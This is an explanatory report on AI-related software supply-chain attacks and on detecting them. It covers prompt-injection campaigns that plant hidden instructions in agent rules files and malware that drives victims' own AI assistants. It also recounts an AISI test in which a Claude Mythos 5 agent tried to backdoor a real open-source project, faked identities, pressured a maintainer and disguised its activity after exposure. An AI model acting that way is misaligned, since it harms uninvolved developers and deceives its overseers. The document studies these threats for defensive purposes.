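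Pezo's better argument is that attackers can rehearse on a coding agent, whereas practising on a particular developer risks discovery. They can ask a popular agent to build a cryptocurrency tool, see which package it picks, and rewrite the malicious package's documentation until the agent picks that one. The same text may then work on many projects that use the same model. Nobody has shown that the attackers behind PromptMink did this, although it would have taken very little effort.

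Attackers can also take advantage when language models recommend packages that don't exist. They can register an invented name and publish malware under it, a technique security researchers call slopsquatting. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) was the first large measurement of the problem, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Many invented names came up again when the researchers repeated a request, which helps attackers predict which names to register.

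Those percentages come from models that are now obsolete, and a coding agent in late 2026 can check the registry before it installs a package. That check catches a name that nobody has registered, but it doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists.

A more recent experiment suggests that package names invented by AI models still spread. A researcher registered one on npm and found downloads from 237 repositories, according to daily.dev's summary of a CSO Online article. The test was harmless and did not measure any model's error rate. AWS calls slopsquatting an emerging technique and expects it to matter more as agents install packages with less human review. That seems plausible, but there is much less evidence of real slopsquatting attacks than there is for PromptMink.

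### Malware that uses the victim's own AI

In late August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for managing large code projects. The malware looked for AI assistants already installed on the victim's machine and gave them written instructions to search for files worth stealing. AWS, which responded to the incident, describes it as an attempt to use generative AI to scale an attack.

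Using a developer's own AI assistant to search for secrets has some advantages for an attacker. Ordinary malware searches for files from a fixed list, while an assistant can work out that a strangely named file contains passwords. The developer pays for the model and may already have given the assistant permission to read the whole disk. But the method works only where such an assistant is installed and follows the malware's instructions. A fixed list is more reliable, and most developers keep their keys in the same few places.

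Attackers have since found ways to manipulate coding assistants through files the assistants routinely read. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* describes TrapDoor, a May 2026 campaign that spread through npm, PyPI and the Rust package registry. Its packages added invisible text to the files where developers keep standing instructions for their coding assistants. An assistant that followed the text would run what looked like a security scan and send the results, including passwords, to the attackers. The attackers also submitted pull requests containing such files to three well-known AI projects. Phoenix Security reports that another company, Socket, detected the packages in under six minutes.

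Other malware has used coding assistants as a place to hide. In April 2026, one worm changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that the malware would start with every new session. This doesn't require deceiving a model, because the settings file starts the program directly. Uninstalling the infected package did not undo the change, which makes containment harder because a developer who removes the package may believe that the problem is over.

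### Spreading from package to package

In September 2025, a worm (malware that copies itself) called Shai-Hulud started to spread through npm. It stole publishing credentials from developers who installed it and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' packages, which then stole credentials from the people who installed them. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, observes that the attacker has nothing more to do once this loop is running.

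Phoenix Security counted more than 500 compromised packages in the first wave. A second wave in November 2025 reached at least 796. Smaller outbreaks, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, followed in spring 2026. In one, the attackers used two stolen accounts to infect 323 packages in 27 minutes.

In August 2026, the ChainDrop worm hit packages with a combined two billion installs a month (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). It began with the release system of one package, keyv, which had 154 million downloads a week (*Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов*, 2026). In September, another worm captured packages on npm and PyPI at once, and it acted when developers ran the code instead of when they installed it (Antipov, 2026, *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*).

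These worms don't need an AI model to spread at machine speed. Publishing a package takes one command, and a short program can repeat that command for every package a stolen credential gives access to. Using a language model for this would add cost and mistakes. The worms spread quickly mainly because registries make publishing easy and some developers hold publishing rights to dozens of packages.

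AI may help attackers between outbreaks, when they revise a worm that defenders have learned to recognise. Phoenix Security found that the makers of one worm, Miasma, switched to a new way of starting their code within 72 hours of publicity about the old one. AI-assisted programming could explain such a quick change, but a competent programmer could also have made it without AI. Copying is another possible explanation, since Malik reports that Shai-Hulud's source code leaked and that imitators built their own worms from it. Leaked code lowers the skill required, much as an AI model would.

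### Counting the attacks

Published counts suggest a steep rise in 2026. They come mostly from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and they count different things.

| Source | What it counted | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Security | Campaigns | 14 | 37, up to 7 June |
| Phoenix Security | Malicious package versions in its index | 111 | 497, up to 7 June |
| Malik, for Rubrik | Incidents | Outside the study | 461, up to 28 July |

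Phoenix Security's figures give the most useful comparison, because one company counted both years. The monthly rate of campaigns it recorded rose about sixfold. Some of that increase may reflect closer attention, and the company acknowledges that it may have seen less of what happened before 2025. Its annual figures, including 6 campaigns for 2024, add up to 57, but it gives the total as 59. Malik's monthly figures have a larger discrepancy, adding up to 228 incidents instead of 461.

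Separating one campaign from another is partly a matter of judgement. Phoenix Security counts successive waves of the same worm as separate campaigns. It also counts the attack on chalk and debug as part of Shai-Hulud, while Amazon attributes it to Sapphire Sleet. Malik attributes the axios attack to the group UNC1069 and lists Sapphire Sleet separately, so even a count of attacks by group would differ from Amazon's.

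Package counts vary even more. A single worm accounted for 226 of the 346 malicious versions that Phoenix Security indexed in May 2026, its busiest month. LiteLLM (2026) counts just over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages in the same outbreak, a lower total because one package can have several infected versions. For ChainDrop, the Russian report gives 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites Aikido's much higher figure.

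Some counts of malicious packages include ones that most people wouldn't call an attack on their users. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes a scheme that flooded npm with automatically generated packages to collect cryptocurrency rewards. Package counts may also omit campaigns that plant malware directly in source code, such as the one described in The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026).

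Attacks probably increased from 2025 to 2026, but none of these counts shows that AI caused the increase. Self-spreading worms account for much of the peak in May. Phoenix Security found that at least 14 of the 59 campaigns it counted used AI agent tools as a route to victims, but this measures how often attackers targeted AI tools, not how often they used AI to carry out attacks.

Malik uses a broader measure and finds that AI featured in about 18% of incidents. He includes theft of credentials for AI services, attacks on software that runs models, malicious add-ons for AI agents, and attacks that AI helped to automate. Only the last category involves AI as the attacker's tool, so an attack like the one on LiteLLM would count towards the 18% even if the attacker had not used AI. The true share of attackers who used AI could still be higher, because much of that use goes unseen.

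## Could an AI agent win the trust of an open-source project?

Nobody has documented an AI agent gaining the right to publish an open-source project's releases and then abusing it. Human attackers have done this, most famously in the XZ Utils backdoor of 2021–2024. In July 2026, during a British government test, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real project in a much more hurried way and failed. Comparing the two gives some idea of which parts of such an attack AI makes easier.

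### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In 2021 one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. That October someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement and kept contributing useful work for more than two years.

In spring 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list. Two of them, named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, wrote that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. The accounts that complained had almost no other presence online, and investigators widely suspect that whoever ran Jia Tan's account also ran these, though nobody has proved it. By June Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Jia Tan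 was accepting changes directly by the end of 2022 and publishing releases by March 2023.

The backdoor came in two releases, in February and March 2024. It would have let someone with a secret key run commands without a password on some Linux machines, through their remote-login service. Most of the malicious code sat in files that looked like test data. The step that activated it was only in the published release archive, so anyone who read only the public source code would have missed it. Another account, Hans Jansen, then asked Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the new release.

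Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while testing database software on a development version of Debian. He noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processor time, traced the delay to XZ, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then, the bad releases had reached mostly test versions of Linux. They would probably have spread to a great many servers if he had ignored the delay.

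Nobody has publicly identified the people behind Jia Tan. As far as anyone knows, they worked without AI, and they had won Collin's trust before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### What AISI's test agents did

On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had attacked real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had run a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

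That agent's job was to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and found a project whose name happened to match a keyword. This led it to a developer whose email domain matched a record on its test machine. It concluded that malware planted in this developer's software would reach the simulated network through an automatic update. The developer had nothing to do with the test, so the attack could not have worked, but the malware could have infected anyone who downloaded the software.

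The software was myNetwork, a network scanning program. Over about 34 hours, the agent submitted a pull request that combined a working bug fix with hidden malware, and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. One was "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, who claimed to have checked the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people and planted hidden instructions for their AI coding tools. When somebody exposed the malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

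### Who noticed

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was the first person known to have raised the alarm. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to contribute to. Reuters (2026) reconstructed the exchange from archived messages and emails. Demir posted a warning that the pull request contained malware, and the agent's two accounts argued in detail that he was wrong. Demir, who thought the accounts were human, told Reuters that their replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone."

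Demir ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Both checks supported his warning, and the maintainer closed the pull request. Testing the code carried some risk, because the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment of an outsider who tested it, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026).

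AISI found out through its general security monitoring, which on the morning of 28 July flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff started to review the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no system built to watch the agents as they worked.

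Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, considers testing without monitoring the common failure in several such incidents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI went through more than 212,000 messages from the 122 runs to reconstruct what had happened. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that it then began scanning about 40,000 older test samples for similar behaviour.

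### How much the test conditions explain

AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, switched off the filters that normally block misuse for hacking, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Some runs on the harder of the two networks also used the instructions for the easier one, and in a number of runs the agent wrongly believed that no solution existed within the rules. This explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents broke the rules even with the right instructions.

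Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" in these conditions. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American much the same: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." They have a point about the word "rogue", but whether the model strayed from its instructions matters less for the safety of open-source projects, because a criminal would instruct it to deceive. The test is useful evidence that, without human guidance, a model can research a maintainer, write a plausible fix and argue its case through several invented people.

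The AISI incident is poor evidence of how often this would happen. AISI warned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely they were elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions came from one of its 35 runs. These rates may not be comparable because, as The Hacker News points out, AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions.

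AISI was also unsure whether the agent understood that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent at one point reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it kept treating the developers as part of the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later examined this question in simulations. They added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then restarted it from just before it submitted the malicious code. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample, although it usually answered correctly when asked whether the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

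They then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would try the same thing. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The low figures for newer Claude models are also uncertain because those models often suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5's reasons for stopping are more worrying for maintainers, because it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account, and seldom the harm.

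All of this still lacks an outside check. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, which evaluates AI models, review the incident independently. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they were sharing the transcripts for that purpose. Anthropic's separate agreement with METR covers other incidents.

### What AI makes cheaper

| | XZ Utils | AISI's test agent |
|---|---|---|
| From first contribution to exposure | About 29 months | Less than two days |
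| Useful work offered | More than two years of contributions | One bug fix |
| Invented identities | Probably several, to complain about delays and promote the bad release | One to vouch for the code, others to send emails |
| Access gained | The right to accept changes and publish releases | None |
| First noticed by | An engineer looking into slow logins | A student looking for work to do |

The agent took a day and a half to carry out a crude version of what Jia Tan did over more than two years, and its haste made it look suspicious. Its account had no history with the project, and it replaced its malware twice after Demir had caught it, which an innocent contributor would be unlikely to do. But the agent had a challenge to finish and no reason to wait, so its haste is weak evidence about whether a model could keep up a slow, friendly relationship with a maintainer.

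Most of what Jia Tan did in the first two years was ordinary programming and polite email, and current agents can do both. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, an agent that spent two hours a week on a project for two years would cost roughly $2,300, and a hundred such agents would cost about $230,000, not counting pay for anyone who set them up and supervised them. Doing the same work by hand would take about 20,800 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person.

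A state could have afforded this before AI, but it could not easily find ten years of a skilled and discreet programmer's time for a scheme that might fail at every project. AI makes extra identities even easier to supply, because one model can write in several voices and keep track of what each has said. AISI found that agents in separate runs picked up accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left on GitHub.

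Even with an AI agent, an operator may still need a year to win a maintainer's trust, and every month adds another chance of a mistake that links the operator's accounts. The operator would also have to keep the agent's behavior consistent while suppliers replace models and ban users.

The change may hurt honest newcomers more than attackers. Two years of good contributions used to be decent evidence of commitment because few people would put in the work for any other reason. If a few thousand dollars can buy the same record, it is much weaker evidence for a maintainer.

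### One operator and hundreds of projects

Piergiorgio Ladisa, a supply-chain security researcher, told Reuters that agents "could dramatically increase the scale at which such attempts can be conducted". With enough attempts, even a low success rate can give an operator a good chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance of success is 1% per project and the attempts are independent, approaching 300 projects gives a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of at least one success. With a 0.1% chance per project, it is still about 26%.

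Real attempts would not be independent. Accounts run by the same model might write alike or share technical traces, and one alert student could expose them all. After AISI contacted GitHub, the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind. Links between accounts help defenders when an operator moves fast and reuses accounts, but help much less if each invented contributor stays with one project and does nothing wrong for a year.

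Winning one project's trust might also gain an operator little, because most open-source projects have few users. Small projects that large ones depend on would be better targets, and many of them have only one maintainer to persuade.

People had apparently begun trying to gain access to several projects at once before AI agents were good enough to help. In April 2024, weeks after the XZ discovery, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reported suspicious emails from people who wanted to become maintainers of one of its popular projects despite having done little for it. It had noticed a similar pattern at two other projects. Nobody gained access, and there was no sign that AI was involved. No comparable campaign by AI agents is known, though a patient one would look like ordinary help from unconnected strangers until it attacked.

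### The load on reviewers

In both cases, the defence depended on people with time to look closely at something odd. AI is already using up some of that time, but the evidence is patchy. AI agents now draft a large share of GitHub's pull requests, but many of these must come from developers using agents on their own projects, which adds nothing to anyone else's workload. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours volunteers spend reviewing AI-written contributions.

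Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI output and that only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. Curl stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit worthless ones. By that spring, Stenberg was describing fewer bad reports but so many good ones that they took up hours of his day. Such reports compete with proposed code for maintainers' attention.

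Better AI may increase maintainers' workload, because they can dismiss obvious nonsense in a minute but need to read a plausible change carefully, even if it turns out to be bad. Some projects have stopped accepting outside contributions. In January 2026, tldraw, a drawing tool for web developers, began automatically closing pull requests from outside contributors.

Refusing an AI agent's contribution can also expose a maintainer to public criticism. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, closed a pull request from an AI agent, which then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping. The agent was open about being an AI, and its code was apparently harmless. The post did not get the code accepted, but a tired volunteer might reasonably give in next time to avoid another argument.

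The accounts that complained to Collin exploited this kind of tiredness. They only needed him to accept help from the one contributor who kept turning up, not to miss a flaw in the code. A maintainer with a long queue of AI-written pull requests has even more reason to welcome a reliable assistant, and AI makes it easier to create a fake one.

Maintainers can use AI to read the queue as well. Demir's use of Claude is an encouraging example, though he already suspected the code when he asked. A model that reviewed every change in XZ's public source might have flagged the odd test files, but it would have missed the step that activated the backdoor, because Jia Tan added that step only to the release archive.

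## Why is it hard to find a few attacks in a very large volume of activity?

Attacks are so rare among harmless activity that a detector can be right almost every time and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand. If it reads a million items and twenty of them are hostile, an analyst will get about a thousand false alarms and at most twenty real ones. This base-rate problem affects registries, security operations centers (SOCs) and AI companies.

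### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to introduce the problem. The test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. If a million people take it, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do about 10,000 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

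The same arithmetic applies to detecting attacks. Bayes' rule gives the precision of a detector, which is the share of flagged items that are actually hostile:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the base rate, the share of all items that are hostile. R is recall, the share of hostile items that the detector flags, and F is the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags. The top of the fraction is the real alerts, and the bottom is all alerts.

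Axelsson imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users that produced 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile, so π was 0.00002. With a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of one in 100,000, about 58% of alerts would be real. Perfect recall would raise that only to 66%. But if the false positive rate were one in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and precision would drop to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that a detector was limited mainly by how well it suppressed false alarms, and less by how well it recognised attacks.

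The formula implies that half of all alerts are real when πR equals (1 − π)F. When attacks are rare, the false positive rate F must therefore be about as small as πR for half the alerts to be real. Several detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his example required, although the best came close.

An alarm that is right half the time may not be good enough. Axelsson cited research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people would lose faith in such an alarm. His hypothetical network would have produced only two or three alerts a day, few enough to investigate properly, but he still expected the person in charge to learn to ignore them.

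Faster computers and better detectors have not removed the problem. Ndichu and colleagues still describe it as a primary cause of alert fatigue. They cite measurements from one large security operations center where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

### A worked example from PyPI

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) describes running a detector in spring 2025 on 91,949 packages published on PyPI over 37 days, or about 2,485 a day. Set to a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 92 malicious packages, or about 2.5 a day. The table shows what would happen at higher false positive rates if the number of finds stayed the same.

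| False positive rate | Malicious packages found per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 25 | 9% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 249 | 1% |

A detector set to flag more packages also catches more of the malicious ones. Out of 216 known malicious packages, Montaruli and colleagues' detector would have found 180 at a false positive rate of 1% and 196 at 10%. This makes the higher settings look better than they do in the table, but each additional find comes with more false alarms as the rate rises. Going from 0.1% to 1% would have found 88 more malicious packages and raised 700 more false alarms, about eight for each additional package. Going from 1% to 10% would have found 16 more and raised 8,371 more false alarms, over 500 for each. If a person spent a minute on each alert, finding each of those 16 packages would take almost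 nine hours.

Higher volume gives reviewers more alerts to check, even if precision stays the same. If PyPI received ten times as many packages and the same share were malicious, the detector at its strictest setting would produce about 25 real alerts and 25 false ones a day. Precision would still be 50%, because the number of items does not appear in Bayes' rule, but somebody would have to review 50 alerts a day instead of five.

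However, harmless and hostile activity may not grow at the same rate. If ten times as many harmless packages arrived while the number of malicious ones stayed the same, only 9% of alerts would be real. Axelsson expected this kind of change because faster computers would produce more records, and he doubted that intrusions would increase as quickly. AI coding tools could have the same effect by helping ordinary developers publish more.

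A rise in attacks has the opposite effect on precision. If attackers published twice as many malicious packages and the detector caught the same share of them, about two-thirds of its alerts would be real, up from half. Analysts would have more reason to trust each alert, but also more real attacks to deal with.

### What AI can change

AI greatly reduces the cost of reading each item. *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) screened 120,000 GitHub repositories for $338, or about 0.3 cents each, and found 564 malicious ones that nobody had previously reported. A person who spent one minute on each repository would have needed 2,000 hours. Most of the saving came from showing the model only the code around risky operations, such as running commands or sending data. In a smaller test, this cut the text the model had to process by 94%.

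A model can also consider more context than a fixed rule, such as whether a package does what its documentation describes. But more context doesn't always help. In a pilot study on 250 malicious repositories, Zhao and colleagues found that a model missed 4.1% of those it could analyse when given the whole repository, but 0.5% when given short extracts. For JavaScript, the rates were 16.3% and 2.0%. The researchers chose the extracts by hand, which probably made the task easier, and the model, DeepSeek-V3, is now old. The pilot also included no harmless code, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the extracts caused more false alarms.

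An AI model can also reach verdicts faster than a person. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a screening system for skill files, which are written instructions that developers download for their coding agents. A check that included an AI model took about 2.2 seconds. At that speed, a model could check the 251 daily alerts in the table's bottom row in about nine minutes, while a person spending a minute on each would need more than four hours.

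A better model can also lower the false positive rate, which matters most for precision. *HIDBench* (2026), a test of AI models on records from individual computers, found that commercial models had substantially lower false positive rates than open ones. All the models had more trouble keeping precision high as the data grew more complex.

The improvement may not carry over to other settings. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 5.5 could find AI agents that an attacker had redirected with hidden instructions. The model wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in one collection and 31.3% in another. If 2% of sessions were attacks, about a third of its alerts would be real in the first collection and about one in twenty in the second.

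### What reading more cannot change

Reading more logs doesn't make attacks a larger share of the activity. If a company has an AI model read all its logs instead of a tenth of them, it will probably catch more attacks, but it will also get about ten times as many false alarms. To make each alert more likely to be a real attack, the company needs a lower false positive rate.

Rarity also makes it hard to measure how good a detector is. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but that result is statistically consistent with a false positive rate as high as 0.4%. At Axelsson's base rate, that rate would produce hundreds of false alarms for every real one. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would have to run it on about 300,000 harmless items without a single false alarm.

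A model also cannot find evidence that nobody recorded. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) found that models missed threats they could recognise only with outside information, such as a package name that imitates a popular one or an author with a bad reputation. An AI agent can close that gap fairly easily by looking up both, but it cannot look up a login that the company never logged or a change to a build system that keeps no history.

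The hardest attacks to find are those that look the same as harmless activity. Suppose an administrator logs in at 2 a.m. to fix a server, and the next night an intruder logs in with the administrator's password and runs the same commands. If the two sessions leave identical records, any detector that flags one will flag the other, however intelligent it is. Only further evidence, such as a repair request or a phone call to the administrator, may distinguish them.

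Harmless activity that only partly resembles an attack also causes false alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that AI models often flagged harmless activity as a possible attack, apparently because they were too sensitive to unusual names and large bursts of activity. Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect directly with a simpler detector, which flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. With attacks making up 2% of all sessions, 12% of its alerts would be real attacks if the harmless sessions were all ordinary, and 4% if they all resembled attacks. A vendor that reports a single false positive rate should therefore say what kind of harmless activity it used to measure it.

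### Two-stage screening

Defenders can save money by having a cheap test look at everything and an AI model look only at what the cheap test flags. The cost is:

cost = N(c₁ + pc₂), where p = πR₁ + (1 − π)F₁

N is the number of items, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs per item of the cheap test and the AI model, respectively. R₁ and F₁ are the cheap test's recall and false positive rate, and p is the share of items that go on to the AI model.

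When attacks are rare, p is almost equal to F₁, so the AI bill depends mainly on how many harmless items the cheap test flags. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (Hossen, Mistry and Kamal, 2026) shows the same problem in cloth inspection, where false alarms removed much of the saving from having few defects. Only 20 of the 249 images showed a defect, but the first stage sent 133 to the second, and 85% of those were false alarms.

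SkillGate shows how the formula works in security. Its first stage checks each file against 530 text patterns. In a test on 1,650 files, 150 of them malicious, the patterns flagged 135 malicious files and 406 harmless ones, so about a third of the files went to the AI model. The model then cut the false alarms from 406 to an average of 17. The system sent the model only the suspicious passages from those files, which was 77% less text than sending every file in full.

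The first stage also caps recall. The patterns missed 15 malicious files, which the AI model therefore never received, so even a perfect model could have caught no more than 90% of the malicious files. The recall of the whole system is R₁ × R₂, where R₂ is the share of hostile items that the model catches among those it receives. SkillGate's model missed about 20 more malicious files, which left an overall recall of 77%. When the same model read every file in full, recall reached only 80%, so the model's mistakes mattered more than the cap in this test, though the cap would matter more with a better model.

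SkillGate's precision of 87.5% also depends on the test's high base rate of 9%. If only one file in 425 were malicious, as in the PyPI example, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 14%.

A second stage is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Agentic Security* using likelihood ratios. A test's likelihood ratio, R/F, is how much more often it flags a hostile item than a harmless one. If two tests make independent errors, their ratios multiply, so two mediocre tests can combine into a good one. The second test adds almost nothing if it repeats the first one's errors. SkillGate partly had this problem, because its most common false alarms came from harmless encoded text in documentation, which matched a first-stage pattern and which the model also flagged as suspicious.

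The PyPI figures allow a rough estimate of what a second stage could achieve. Suppose a registry set its detector to a 10% false positive rate and gave the flagged packages to an AI model that did as well on them as SkillGate's model did on skill files. The registry would find about 4.5 malicious packages a day, with about 10 false alarms. The detector alone, set to a 1% false positive rate, found slightly more malicious packages, but with about 21 false alarms. In this example, adding the AI model would roughly halve the false alarms, but most alerts would still be false.

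### An opponent who can test and retry

Accuracy, the share of all items a detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure when attacks are rare. At the strictest setting, the PyPI detector was 99.78% accurate even though it missed 124 of the 216 malicious packages. A detector that flagged nothing would have been 99.76% accurate.

Recall is a better measure, but it is still an average over the attacks in a test. Many tests contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a defender would meet. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed samples. Changing the base rate in the formula corrects for that. It can't correct for attackers who change their behaviour in response to the detector, and only one of the eleven evaluations tested against such attackers.

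An attacker who can try several versions of an attack needs only one to get through. If a detector catches 95% of versions, 20 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success. In practice, a detector that recognises something every version must do, such as sending out passwords, may catch all 20. But an attacker who learns from each failure can have a much higher chance of success than independent attempts would give.

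Montaruli and colleagues tested this with a program that repeatedly rewrote malicious packages to lower the detector's suspicion score without changing what the packages did. Recall fell from 95% to 24%. After the researchers trained the detector on rewritten packages, it caught 87% of a new set designed to evade it. But the new set used the same kinds of disguise as the training data, and a real attacker could invent others.

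Evasion can be even simpler when a detector relies on something the attacker controls. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had learned to associate attacks with short text. When they added 1,200 characters of padding to the attacker's text, the share of attacks it detected fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still have worked on the agents.

How much an attacker can learn about a detector depends on their access to it. An attacker who tests malware by uploading it to a registry leaves evidence with each attempt and may lose the account, while one with a copy of the detector can practise in private. Axelsson predicted in 2000 that sellers of commercial detectors would not be able to keep their detection rules secret from intruders. Yang and colleagues have published SkillGate's rules, which lets other people check and improve them but also lets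 attackers test malware against them. Their evaluation assumes an attacker who has not seen the rules and doesn't know that SkillGate is in use.

Some evidence suggests that attackers did not always disguise their malware. When Montaruli and colleagues monitored PyPI in late 2024, only about a quarter of the malicious packages their detectors found used the kind of disguise the team had studied. This count leaves out packages disguised well enough to escape the detectors. Disguising a package also took more effort then, before attackers such as those behind PromptMink started using AI to rewrite their malware.

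## How well can AI screen the packages that registries publish?

AI can read every new package on a large registry at modest cost, and the best systems catch more than nine in ten malicious packages in tests. But most malware in those tests is small and simple. The results are much weaker evidence of how well AI can detect the attacks that have hurt the most users in 2026, in which someone added malicious code to a package that thousands of organisations already trusted.

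### How a screener works

Screening is difficult because harmless and malicious packages use the same functions. A package that runs a command on the user's computer may be finishing its own installation or letting an intruder in. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the gap between capability and intent, and traces most detectors' errors to it. The new version of paper-dates, the invented invoice package, copies passwords to an outside address. There are four main ways to look for this theft.

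Rule-based tools search a package's code for patterns that people have specified. A crude rule might flag every package that contacts the internet, which would catch paper-dates but also many legitimate packages. A better rule follows data through the program and raises an alert only if sensitive data, such as a password, ends up in an outgoing message. GuardDog, an open-source scanner from the company Datadog, has rules like this. They run quickly and are easy to check, but someone has to write new ones when attackers change their methods.

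A trained classifier learns from packages that people have already labelled harmless or malicious. It reduces each package to a list of numbers, such as how often the code calls functions that read files and how random its text looks (random-looking text may be encoded). It then learns which combinations of numbers were typical of malware. The PyPI detector that Montaruli and colleagues built this way counts calls to 215 sensitive functions. A classifier doesn't need hand-written rules, but it may fail on malware unlike its examples.

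Another method is to install the package on an isolated machine and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. Disguising the code does little to hide malware from this test, because the malware still has to read passwords to steal them. However, it may wait a few days or check whether it is on a real developer's computer before it does anything.

A language model can assess what the code is for. It can read the documentation for paper-dates and flag that a package that formats dates has no obvious reason to send data. This comes closest to what a human analyst does, but it is slower than the other methods and its mistakes are harder to predict.

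### Eleven detectors on the same packages

Guo and colleagues compared 11 tools, some of them in several versions, on 6,420 malicious npm releases and 7,288 popular harmless packages. They ranked the tools by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A tool that flagged every malicious package but was wrong in half its alerts would score 67%.

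| Tool | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
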